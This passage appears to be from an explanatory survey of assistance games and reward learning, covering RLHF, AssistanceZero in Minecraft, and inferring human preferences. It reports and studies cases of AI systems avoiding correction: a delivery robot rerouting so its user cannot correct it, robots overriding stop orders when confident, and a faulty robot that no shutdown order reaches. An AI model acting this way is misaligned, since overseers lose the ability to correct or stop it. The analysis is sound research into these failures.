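A short calculation shows why the problem then splits in two. During the action phase, nothing reveals any more about θ, so the belief b stays fixed. If V_θ is the total reward that a policy would earn for a given θ, its expected reward is Σ_θ b(θ) · V_θ. Rewards add up, so this equals the total it would earn from the average reward function

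r̄(s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) · r_θ(s, a)

The action phase is now an ordinary MDP with a known reward function, and the control module needs only r̄ from the learning module.

In the tea-or-coffee problem with p = 0.6, r̄ gives 2 points for tea and −2 for coffee, so the control module fetches tea. Asking first would earn 8, but r̄ doesn't reflect this. The control module of a reward learner assumes that its uncertainty will never be reduced, whereas QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will be resolved after the next step.

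An assistant could always choose to communicate first and act later, so if its model is right, the best assistance policy is at least as good as the best reward learning policy. Shah and colleagues describe three useful behaviours that the restrictions on reward learning rule out.

### Planning around an answer that comes later

Alice wants a pie, but she is at the office and the robot cannot reach her. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three need the same crust, so an assistant makes the crust, waits for Alice, asks her about the filling and then finishes the pie.

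To see what this saves, suppose Alice will be home in an hour. The crust takes 40 minutes, and filling and baking the pie takes another 50. The three fillings are equally likely to be the one Alice wants. The right pie is worth 12 points and a wrong one 3, and Alice loses a point for every ten minutes she waits.

| Plan | Alice waits | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| guess the filling and start now | 30 minutes | 6 − 3 = 3 |
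| wait for Alice, ask, then start | 90 minutes | 12 − 9 = 3 |
| make the crust, ask, then fill it | 50 minutes | 12 − 5 = 7 |

A reward learner can follow either of the first two plans but not the third, because its control module has no "ask Alice" action. Making the crust first is a shared step, like boiling the water for tea or coffee, but it makes sense only in a plan that includes asking Alice later.

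### Asking only what matters

Shah imagines a new household robot that works by reward learning. It asks when you like to have dinner, which is reasonable. Then it asks what colour you would paint your house, and where you would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three questions are relevant to your reward function. The last one is pointless because the situation will probably never come up, but the control module makes that prediction, not the part of the robot that learns the reward. An assistant can wait to ask until there is some sign that aliens are coming.

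A designer could fix part of this by giving the learning module a forecast of which questions are likely to matter, but the robot would still have to choose its questions before it knew which ones did. Suppose there are 50 possible questions, each with a 2% chance of becoming relevant. An answer is worth 20 points if its question becomes relevant and nothing otherwise, and asking a question loses the robot 2 points for interrupting the human.

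| Policy | Expected points |
|---|---|
| ask everything at the start | 50 × (0.02 × 20 − 2) = −80 |
| ask nothing | 0 |
| ask each question if it becomes relevant | 50 × 0.02 × (20 − 2) = 18 |

The sensible reward learner asks nothing and gives up the 18 points. But waiting to ask helps only if the robot can reach Alice when the question comes up. If she will be on a plane then, the robot may do better to ask beforehand, which an assistant can also do.

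Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a related difference with language models by comparing REVOIR, which asks a clarifying question only when the answer is likely to improve the response, with two methods that ask to reduce uncertainty about what the user means. With GPT-5.4-mini, all three gave similarly accurate answers to ambiguous questions, but the other two asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as REVOIR.

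### Learning from ordinary work

In the third behaviour, the robot doesn't need to ask questions. Shah's kitchen robot starts with something obviously useful, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher. Meanwhile, the human begins to collect ingredients for a pie. The robot notices and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

The first kitchen robot made the same inference from a bag of flour. A reward learner could make it too, but it would first watch the human bake an entire pie and help only the next time. Someone who bakes every morning would go one morning without help, but for someone who bakes once a year or never makes the same thing twice, help during the first attempt may be the only help that matters. To help that early, the robot needs a good deal of prior information about kitchens and what people tend to want in them, or it will be too uncertain to act on a few ingredients.

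### Why taking turns does not fix it

Alternating between learning and control, with ten steps of each in turn, fails because during each control stage the robot still plans without taking into account what it will learn in the next stage. Shah says that people often suggested this compromise, so the paper covers it, under the name interactive reward learning, to explain this flaw.

This can be worse than a missed opportunity. An article on the website Arbital describes a robot that has to deliver a package. The robot assigns probability 0.6 to the user wanting the package at home and 0.4 to the user wanting it at the office. Delivering it to the right place earns 1 point, and delivering it to the wrong one earns 0. One route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot heading home but wants the package at the office, they will say so, and the robot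 will change course.

Whether the robot takes that route depends on how it values the two possible deliveries while planning:

| How the robot values a delivery | Passing the restaurant | Avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| as if home were certainly right | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| by the average of both possibilities at present | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| by what the user actually wants | 1.00 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the robot expects the user to send it to the office 40% of the time, which is a failure under its current reward function. It would take a detour that loses it up to 0.4 points to avoid being corrected. Averaging the two reward functions reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. In the last row, the robot would accept the same loss to meet the user.

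The problem arises if the robot can predict that feedback will change its behaviour. A robot that cannot predict this has no reason to hide from the user or to seek them out.

The article suggests two solutions. One is to fix the robot's objective as whatever all the evidence will support, including evidence it has not seen yet. The last row of the table does this, and so does an assistance POMDP, where θ stays fixed and only the belief changes. The other is to teach the robot what people think of its conduct. Anyone asked whether the robot should avoid them to escape correction would say no, and the robot could learn that just as it learns where to deliver packages. The article calls this solution less principled but much easier to apply to programs that cannot calculate a full belief, which include every large system in use.

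### Harder to compute, harder to train

The most immediate objection is that assistance problems are hard to solve exactly, while a reward learner's control module only has to solve an ordinary MDP. Shah accepts the objection. The paper assumes optimal agents and is about whether people would want optimal behaviour in this model. It leaves open how to produce that behaviour.

Researchers have made some progress with approximations since then. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found the first provably efficient learning methods for repeated assistance games. REVOIR works with goals described in ordinary language, but its question-answering test uses only five possible intentions at a time, all proposed by a language model.

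An approximate assistant is not guaranteed to do at least as well as a reward learner. REVOIR's kitchen test shows how much the quality of the approximation matters, because choosing good questions helped more there than being free to ask them later. REVOIR was under the two-phase restriction, so it had to ask all its questions before it started to cook, but it still beat a specially trained model that could ask at any time.

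Assistance and reward learning both depend on a model of the human, which may be wrong. Reward learning has to assume something about how people's choices relate to their preferences. An assistant also uses its model to predict what the human will do. The pie plan works only if the robot is right that Alice will come home, hear the question and answer it.

A different objection is that the argument gives little guidance on how to build such a system. Shah distinguishes between what an AI system does and how people train it, and says the paper is mainly about what the system does. The two are close in a hand-built planner, because the designer writes down the belief and the rule for updating it. With a neural network, the designer only rewards behaviour on training examples. A network might ask Alice about the filling because it represents several things she could want, or just because it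 has learned that questions about fillings score well. Networks of either kind would behave alike in familiar kitchens but could differ in an unfamiliar one.

The reply is that a description of good behaviour is useful even without a method for producing it. Human feedback can train a system to behave like an assistant or like a reward learner, so developers have to decide which they want. Shah still thought that AI systems should combine learning and control, but planned no further technical research on the model and thought that developing new algorithms to solve it directly was a less effective use of time.

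### What preference training leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most widely used form of learning from feedback. In its classic form, people compare pairs of responses from a language model, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the preference data as a proxy, needed because nobody can write down precisely what people want from a response.

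Standard RLHF looks a lot like reward learning. It is even simpler than the control problems above because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, it has no state transitions. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the model writes one response, the response gets one score, and the episode ends. The preference model therefore scores a clarifying question on its own, with no credit for the better answer it would make possible a turn later.

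Recent work has made reward learning more active. The method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) keeps collecting feedback during training and shows people the responses that will teach the reward model the most. The results suggest that it could need 1,000 times less data than collecting all the feedback beforehand. But the questions go to the people who provide training data, and the method does not teach the finished model when to ask its user a question.

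A system trained through reward learning can still face an assistance problem every time someone uses it. RLHF estimates what raters prefer in general, but each new user has their own goal. By then the model's weights are usually fixed, and it must infer that goal from the conversation alone. Laidlaw and colleagues criticise RLHF for leaving out both the back-and-forth of helping someone and the uncertainty about their goal.

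### Training on whole conversations

Developers can restore some of this by rewarding the result of a whole conversation instead of a single response. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a small language model this way. Each simulated user had an intent hidden from the assistant, and a conversation could last up to five exchanges. Two other language models that knew the intent then scored the conversation. Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's transition function. The setup is an assistance POMDP with a learned network in place of an explicit belief.

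Training requires simulated users because it takes a huge number of conversations. Shah said on TalkRL that an agent would become good at working with people if it could practise with a varied group of real people for a million episodes, but that nobody can arrange this.

How much the training helps depends on the simulation. Suh and colleagues compared a language model told to play the part of a user with one trained on real users' messages. They then asked 283 people to compare the resulting assistants with the original model:

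| Simulated user in training | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|
| language model playing a role | 51% |
| model trained on real messages | 58% |

The first result is no better than chance. Role-playing models tend to cooperate and write clear, predictable messages, while real people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. In a separate automated test, using a larger role-playing model did not produce a better assistant, but using a larger model trained on real messages did. The advantage of training on real messages over role-playing was greatest in creative writing, where success depends on following what the user wants over several turns. In maths and programming, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference.

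Other projects more directly train models to decide when to ask. In *SpeakRL* (2025), practising on dialogues with ambiguous requests raised a model's success rate on a set of task-oriented conversations from 26% to 46%, slightly above the 44% of Claude Sonnet 4, a much more general model. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) withholds parts of each request and varies how much the assistant may ask, then tests the assistant with real users, measuring the quality of the result and the burden on them.

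These methods also depend on the simulated user. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question for the information in the simulated user's answer. The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous queries when GPT-4o played the user, but on 46% when a much smaller model did. The smaller model sometimes gave answers that did not match what its user was supposed to want, so even good questions earned little reward.

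Training on conversations can restore two of Shah's three behaviours: asking when a question becomes relevant, and planning around the answer. But this works only if the conversation can continue after the assistant acts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that earlier methods for training clarification typically end the conversation as soon as the assistant commits to an answer. The model can then ask questions before answering, but it cannot try something, see the reaction and adjust. Learning what the human wants and acting on it therefore remain separate phases within the conversation.

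Assistants are still rarely trained to learn from watching the user work. In the training by Suh and colleagues, the user only writes messages. In REVOIR's kitchen, the user leaves all the cooking to the assistant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave for future work the tasks in which both the user and the assistant act. An assistant trained only in settings like these gets no practice at using the user's actions to decide how to help, such as fetching the eggs when the user reaches for the flour.

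## AssistanceZero: an assistant for building in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that finds out what people want only by watching them work. It helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft, and the two can't exchange messages. Only the player sees a plan of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues count fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier experiments with assistance games, and even Fern and colleagues' folder program had only 226. A program can list that many goals and give each one a probability, but the building game has over 10⁴⁰⁰, which is too many to list.

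### The building game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block. At every time step, the player and the assistant can each move one cell, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions, but most are invalid at any moment because they can only reach nearby cells and can't break air. Both have unlimited blocks, which makes the assistant's job harder because it can't help just by collecting materials.

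The houses come from an earlier study in which people built any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of them to fit the grid, and kept some houses aside for testing. With ten choices per cell, 400 cells alone allow 10⁴⁰⁰ combinations. But people's houses are far from random, so an assistant can infer a good deal about the rest of a house from a few blocks.

The assistant sees the whole grid, both players' positions and who last changed each cell. Only the human's plan is hidden. Some kinds of help, such as digging out the foundation once the human has marked its outline, require little knowledge of the plan, while others, such as adding the final decorations, require a lot.

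The shared reward is the drop in the number of blocks that still have to be placed or broken, so a correct action earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, whether the player or the assistant takes it. The reward includes no penalty for the player's effort. The assistant is useful because two builders collect the same points sooner than one, and training discounts later rewards by 5% per step. At that rate, a block placed 20 steps from now counts for 36% of one placed immediately.

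### Why PPO learned to build almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first chose a fixed model of the player, which turned the game into an assistance POMDP, and trained an assistant with PPO. Chan and colleagues had used PPO successfully in the assistive bandit, with four arms and 50 rounds. PPO is model-free, meaning it learns from rewards without predicting what will happen next.

PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but it gave the simulated player no help when the plan was hidden. An untrained assistant places blocks almost at random, and most of them are wrong, so it learns early on that building loses points. It then stops building before it has learned to infer the plan from the player's moves.

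Even good guesses are hard to learn from because their rewards are noisy. Suppose the assistant places a block that is 60% likely to be right, and earns 1 point if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It earns 0.2 points on average, but it would take about 100 attempts for the average to reach twice its standard error. The reward is also shared, so the total that PPO learns from includes whatever the player earns over the following steps. If that part varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, reaching the same threshold takes about 1,000 attempts. PPO has ways to reduce this noise, but they don't remove it.

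Laidlaw and colleagues tried more than 20 versions. Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed helped a little, but it changed the problem. They warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the player from building and placing the blocks itself. They also gave it extra credit for choosing the right kind of block for a cell. The best version used both changes but built only 7% of the house.

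### Predicting the house, then planning

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy signal. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates these two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves.

AlphaZero needs to know what each move leads to and how good the result is. In the building game, the next state depends on what the player does, and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with a memory to predict both. Given everything that has happened so far, the network produces four outputs:

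- a probability for each of the assistant's actions, as a first guess at what to do
- the total reward to expect from here on
- for each cell, the probability of each kind of block in the finished house
- a probability for each action the player might take next

The third output is the assistant's belief about the goal. It consists of 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The reward is a sum over cells, so these probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of any single action. If a cell has a 70% chance of being brick, placing a brick there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average.

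A separate probability for each cell can't express that several cells belong together, for example that a wall has the same height along its whole length. The network compensates by revising its prediction for every cell after every move. Suppose the assistant gives each of 20 cells a 70% chance of being part of a wall's top row and fills them all in. The player then breaks one of the blocks. Because the network was trained on many houses with level walls, it might lower the probability for the other 19 cells to 5%. Breaking each of those blocks would now earn 0.9 points on average, so the assistant starts to take the row down.

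To choose an action, the assistant runs a tree search made up of many short simulations:

1. It picks one of its own actions, using the score below.
2. It draws a player action from the network's predictions.
3. It applies both actions to the grid and estimates the reward from its belief about the house.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a sequence of actions it has not tried before. There the network estimates the remaining reward.
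5. It uses the total to update the average value of every action along the way.

The score in the first step is

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the average value of action a so far, π(a) is the network's first guess, n(a) is how often the search has tried a at this point, N is the number of tries for all actions together, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. After 100 simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

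The estimate in step 3 uses the belief from before the player's move for the assistant's own action, because the assistant chose without seeing that move, and the belief from after the move for the player's action. If the assistant thinks a block is 70% likely to be right and the simulated player breaks it, this would count as a loss of 0.4 points under the earlier belief. But a player who can see the plan seldom breaks a correct block, so the move is evidence that the block was wrong.

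In this search, unlike in QMDP, the assistant learns only what each simulated move reveals, so it can recognise when it is worth waiting for more evidence.

During training, the program has access to the true house and the simulated player's actions, so it can directly correct the network's prediction for each cell at every step, while PPO has only the noisy rewards to learn from. The network tended to fit its predictions to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalised it for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, and without a memory it built nothing useful.

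The table shows the results for 1,000 games with houses that were not used in training. The player's actions include only placing and breaking blocks.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well in these games without the tree search, using only the network's output, so the search's benefit came during training. The listed settings give AssistanceZero about 8.2 million time steps of training and PPO 4.9 million, so the comparison is not perfectly even. But PPO's best result was so weak that the extra training alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

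### How to imitate a player

All this depends on the simulated player, because an assistant that works well with a simulation may still fail with people. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models of three types. The first type uses reinforcement learning to build houses as well as possible. One of these models, trained with PPO, includes some randomness to approximate Boltzmann rationality. The second type imitates recorded players. The third, piKL, combines the two by planning ahead for reward, starting from what the imitation model would do.

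The recordings covered only 18 games by five people. In half of them, an experienced Minecraft player acted as the assistant without seeing the plan. Because there were so few games, Laidlaw and colleagues created extra examples by randomly swapping the kinds of blocks.

They measured how well each model predicted real players by its cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the player's actual move), where lower is better. They also measured how much of a house each model had finished after a given time.

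| Human model | Cross-entropy, player alone | Finished after 5 minutes | Finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| real players | – | 42% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89, using natural logarithms, means the model typically gave the player's actual move a probability of about 15%. The PPO model typically gave the actual move a probability of about five in a million. It builds far faster than people do and often gives almost no probability to moves that people make.

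The imitation model predicts single moves best but builds too slowly. Its small errors accumulate until it reaches situations the recorded players never faced, where it performs poorly. Planning with piKL corrects this but makes the predictions slightly less accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues set how closely piKL followed the imitation model so that it matched the speed of real players.

The best imitation model also had a memory. Without it, the model's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13. The basic assistance POMDP assumes that the human looks only at the present state, but these players' earlier moves helped to predict their next one. This may be partly because players differ in skill, which a model with a memory can infer from their earlier moves.

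Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models generally produced the best assistants, and the two pure reinforcement-learning models produced the worst. For the remaining tests, they used a piKL model based on all 18 games. This model plans as if its partner will do nothing. The simulated player therefore never places a block just to show the assistant something, so the assistant learns from ordinary building.

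### Practice compared with copying

Most language models learn to predict text and then to imitate good answers before any training on human preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues built two assistants in a similar way. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a player's next move without seeing the plan, and it acted when it was confident about that move, much like a program that autocompletes code. The second started from the first and then learned to copy the experienced player who had acted as the assistant in recorded games.

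| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| predicts the player | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| copies an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated player 27% of their actions, and the other two assistants saved about 2%. However, the copying assistant learned from only nine games by a single expert. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of these games, but a large collection of expert games might have made the copying assistant much better.

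They didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF either. RLHF for language models usually has people compare single responses, and the equivalent in this game would be to compare single actions. More than half of the assistant's actions are movements, and it would be hard to say whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up. People could judge longer stretches of building instead, but nobody has tested that in this game. Practising with a simulated player beat copying a few games, but without this comparison we don't know whether it would also beat training on human preferences.

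### Sixteen people and their houses

Laidlaw and colleagues then had sixteen people build houses in the real game, giving each person a different house that none of the assistants had seen. After a practice round alone, each person built the same house four more times: alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human assistant who couldn't see the plan either. The order varied because people get faster when they build the same house again. The researchers told the participants nothing about the assistants.

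| Assistant | Average helpfulness (1 to 5) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| copies an expert | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

With AssistanceZero, people placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone (p < 0.05), though this was a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the more common two-sided test. The assistant's ability to learn from corrections impressed participants. In one game, it built the walls one block too high, and after the player broke one of the extra blocks, it helped break the rest. In another, the player started a roof, and the assistant continued it while the player worked on a different part of the house.

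The human expert had no more information about the house than AssistanceZero did, so the 0.9-point gap between them suggests that the program still missed evidence or used it poorly.

The players also knew exactly what they wanted. Their plan never changed, and they could display it as a transparent outline in the game. Someone designing their own house might change their mind or get ideas from what the assistant builds. The study measured actions and opinions within one session, so it doesn't show whether people would learn to work better with the assistant over time or grow tired of correcting it.

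### Can the approach reach large models?

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that assistance games are a tractable way to train assistants in complex environments, and hope that the approach will eventually replace RLHF for language models. Chan was much more pessimistic when looking back on the bandit paper in 2026. Chan thought that models of this kind never really caught on because they were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and that they had not been very fruitful as theory either. By 2022 RLHF had become the standard method instead.

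AssistanceZero shows that assistance POMDPs can be solved even when the possible goals don't fit on a short list. It is weaker evidence about large models, because the network plays only one game and the method relies on several convenient features of that game. The goal divides into cells, the reward is summed over those cells, and the training program can simulate the game about 100 times as fast as Minecraft runs. A request for a better cover letter has none of these features. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who build on the same theory, write that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't be applied to goals and conversations in ordinary language.

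Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to adapt the approach to conversations. Messages would take the place of actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, which knew the task, would judge the result at the end. If the goal is a set of tests for a program, some hidden from the user, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs the user would never notice, whereas under RLHF it can be enough for the code to look right.

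Zhou, Jiang and colleagues built something close to the programming version in *SWEET-RL* (2025), a month before AssistanceZero appeared. Their assistant gets a short description of a function and has up to ten rounds of conversation to find out the details. A language model plays the user and can see a reference solution. The assistant earns a point only if its code passes all ten hidden tests.

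A single point at the end makes it hard to tell which question was useful, much like the noisy reward that made PPO fail in Minecraft. Zhou and colleagues solve this by training a second model, a critic, that scores each message and has access to the reference solution, which the assistant never sees. If the solution treats refunds differently from sales, the critic can give credit for a question about refunds as soon as the assistant asks it. AssistanceZero also uses the hidden goal during training, but to teach the assistant to predict it. In experiments where all the users were simulated, the assistant's success rate was about six percentage points higher with the critic than with other methods for training on whole conversations.

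Other researchers use assistance POMDPs mainly to measure how well assistants understand a request. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user who wants a particular toy excavator might say only "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant talks to the user, then has to pick the right task from 15 similar ones. On average, 14 models succeeded 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in office work and 32% in programming, while people in the assistant's role reached 48%. GPT-5.4 usually chose a task after one or two turns. These numbers are probably out of date, because the models ran with as little reasoning as possible and stronger ones have come out since. Further training improved a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, but it still did worse than people.

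Suh and colleagues' comparison showed that the choice of simulated user matters for language models, as it did in Minecraft. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), too, the best assistants had practised with specially trained simulated users. Taking the reward from the simulated user worked better than asking a separate judge and needed much less computation. But it removes a safeguard in Laidlaw and colleagues' sketch, where the judge would still give a low score to an assistant that fooled the simulated user.

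In most of these projects, the simulated user only talks. *InfoPO* (2026) also trains assistants for customer support, where the simulated user can sometimes act on the shared system too, as the player does in Minecraft. The most direct successor, presented in Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, is an open-source Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero setup and learns from people's actions as they play. The company argues that this provides preference data more cheaply than asking people to compare responses, and plans to extend the method beyond games.

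In language-model research so far, assistants practise with users whose goals they can't see, but they usually have no explicit belief about the goal and don't search ahead. REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, has such a belief and searches ahead, both in a limited way. But its belief covers only the intentions that the language model lists, so if none of them is what the user wants, changing their weights can't fix that.

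## When the assistant's model of the human is wrong

The bandit experiments showed that an assistant trained for the wrong kind of learner can do harm. Some errors in an assistant's model of the human remain no matter how much it observes the human.

### Goals and errors can look the same

Suppose an assistant that makes tea has watched someone add sugar every morning. Two explanations fit equally well:

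| Person | What they want | How they choose | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational | sugar | always the best action | add sugar |
| perverse | no sugar | always the worst action | add sugar |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) puts this in general terms. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The assistant can observe only the behaviour p(R). For every planner there is an opposite planner −p, which treats each reward function as if its sign were reversed. The two reversals cancel, so −p with the reward −R produces the same behaviour as p with R.

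Suppose the assistant thinks the person is rational with probability 0.99 and perverse with probability 0.01, and that sugar and no sugar are equally likely goals. After seeing the person add sugar one morning, it believes with probability 0.99 that the person wants sugar. After a thousand such mornings the probability is still 0.99, because a rational person who wants sugar and a perverse person who doesn't would act identically every morning. An assistant that never considered the perverse person would be certain after a single morning. If it were wrong, it would add sugar forever, and nothing the person did at the sugar bowl would change its belief.

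Many people make the same mistake repeatedly. Shah gave the podcast host Daniel Filan the example of someone who prefers two chocolates in 31 days to one chocolate in 30 days, but takes the one chocolate when the thirtieth day comes. The Boltzmann formula allows for random mistakes but accounts poorly for a mistake that someone makes every time, so an assistant that relies on it will conclude that the person wanted the single chocolate all along.

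With K = 1 and a difference of 2 points between the options, a person who prefers to wait takes the single chocolate with probability 0.12, and a person who prefers not to wait takes it with probability 0.88. Seeing the person take the single chocolate ten times therefore multiplies the odds that they prefer not to wait by about 485 million. If that conclusion is wrong, an assistant that started with odds of a million to one against it would still end up 99.8% sure of it.

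### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three absurd explanations are then about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
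- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to do anything else, and always fails.

The absurd explanations each need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation must also specify how strong each bias is, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations. It also cannot distinguish the realistic explanation from its mirror image, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the program.

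The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is supported by argument but not proved, and the results assume a reasonable programming language. But without any assumption about how people plan, the assistant could do a lot of damage. Whatever it does, some reward function fits all the human behaviour it has seen and makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Designers therefore have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which define what counts as a goal or a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree, so they must share some that they did not learn from observation alone.

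Shah and colleagues tried to infer a person's goals using only weak assumptions about how the person plans. They trained a neural network to learn a simulated person's planner and reward function together. With no extra assumptions, acting on the learned reward function earned about zero reward on average, no better than acting on a random one. Shah told Filan about two remedies. The network can start as a nearly perfect planner and change only as far as the person's behaviour requires, or it can first learn the person's biases on tasks where the researchers already know the reward. Both remedies assume that the person has the same biases in similar tasks. The only way to avoid such assumptions is to stop inferring goals.

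### When disobedience helps

Confusing goals with errors is especially risky when the human gives orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. As in an assistance game, only the human knows the goal, but the human sometimes gives the wrong order. For example, a self-driving car should give up control when its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches it to manual by accident.

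They measure the benefit of letting the robot decide by its autonomy advantage:

Δ = expected reward from the robot's choice − expected reward from the order

A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0. Milli and colleagues analyse repeated choices that do not affect one another. They prove that a robot with a correct model and an exact belief never has a negative Δ, and that always obeying is optimal only if the human never makes mistakes. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only correct orders. If the human is less reliable, the robot eventually gains more from disobeying, but it also takes longer to learn.

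The guarantee depends on the model. Take someone who orders tea on 80% of mornings and coffee on 20%, where the right drink earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. Once the robot has seen enough orders, it can either keep obeying or always bring tea:

| Why the orders vary | Robot obeys | Robot always brings tea |
|---|---|---|
| the person always wants tea but misspeaks one morning in five | 6 | 10 |
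| the person wants coffee one morning in five | 10 | 6 |

The orders are the same in both rows. A robot that assumes a fixed taste gains 4 points a morning in the first row and loses 4 in the second, where its model lacks a feature. Perhaps the person wants coffee after a bad night, and the robot's model doesn't include sleep.

Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models of the human had too few or too many features. A robot that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still eventually reached the highest possible advantage. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include more of them.

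A cruder estimate also helps. Milli and colleagues studied a robot that ignores its prior and uses whichever reward parameters make the orders most likely. If it assumes the wrong K, all its estimated values grow or shrink by the same factor, so it still picks the same actions. The ideal robot uses the full belief, which depends on K, so a wrong K can change its actions, as in the kitchen.

The cruder robot also obeys the first order it receives, as long as some reward parameters would make that order the best. Milli and colleagues turned this into a test for missing features. The robot obeys ten orders, then checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If that share is clearly below 100%, the orders do not fit the robot's features, and it obeys from then on. In simulations, robots with this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just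 as well when none were.

A robot can also treat a strange action as a warning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that a robot would typically lose confidence and do nothing if it saw the human do something very unlikely under every goal, such as placing a block far from the others.

### How confidence ends deference

A robot that maximises expected reward defers to an order only if the order can change its mind. Imagine that it is 99% sure its plan is good. A good plan earns 10 points, a bad one loses 10, and stopping earns nothing. The human tells it to stop 95% of bad plans and, by mistake, 5% of good ones. When the order to stop arrives, the robot's belief that the plan is good becomes

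0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.84

Carrying on is still worth 6.8 points on average, so the robot ignores the order. If it had been only 90% sure before the order, its belief would have dropped to 0.32 and it would have stopped. It ignores the order whenever it starts out more than 95% sure.

If the 99% is accurate, the robot is right to ignore the order, because 84% of such orders are mistakes. But if the 99% comes from a wrong model, the robot has overruled the person who could have prevented the damage.

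Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error can have the same effect whatever the robot believes about the hidden parameter. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, the program contains a plus sign instead of the minus sign:

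| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| safe action | 1 | 1 |
| risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| risky action, as the faulty robot calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot values the risky action above the safe one in both columns, so no order can make it choose the safe one. The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of games, and these games contribute −2.5 points to the average over all games. No game earns more than 2 points, so the overall average is negative whatever the human does.

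Carey then adds a shutdown order and tries several ways to make the robot follow it. The last column gives the best average reward the human can achieve.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
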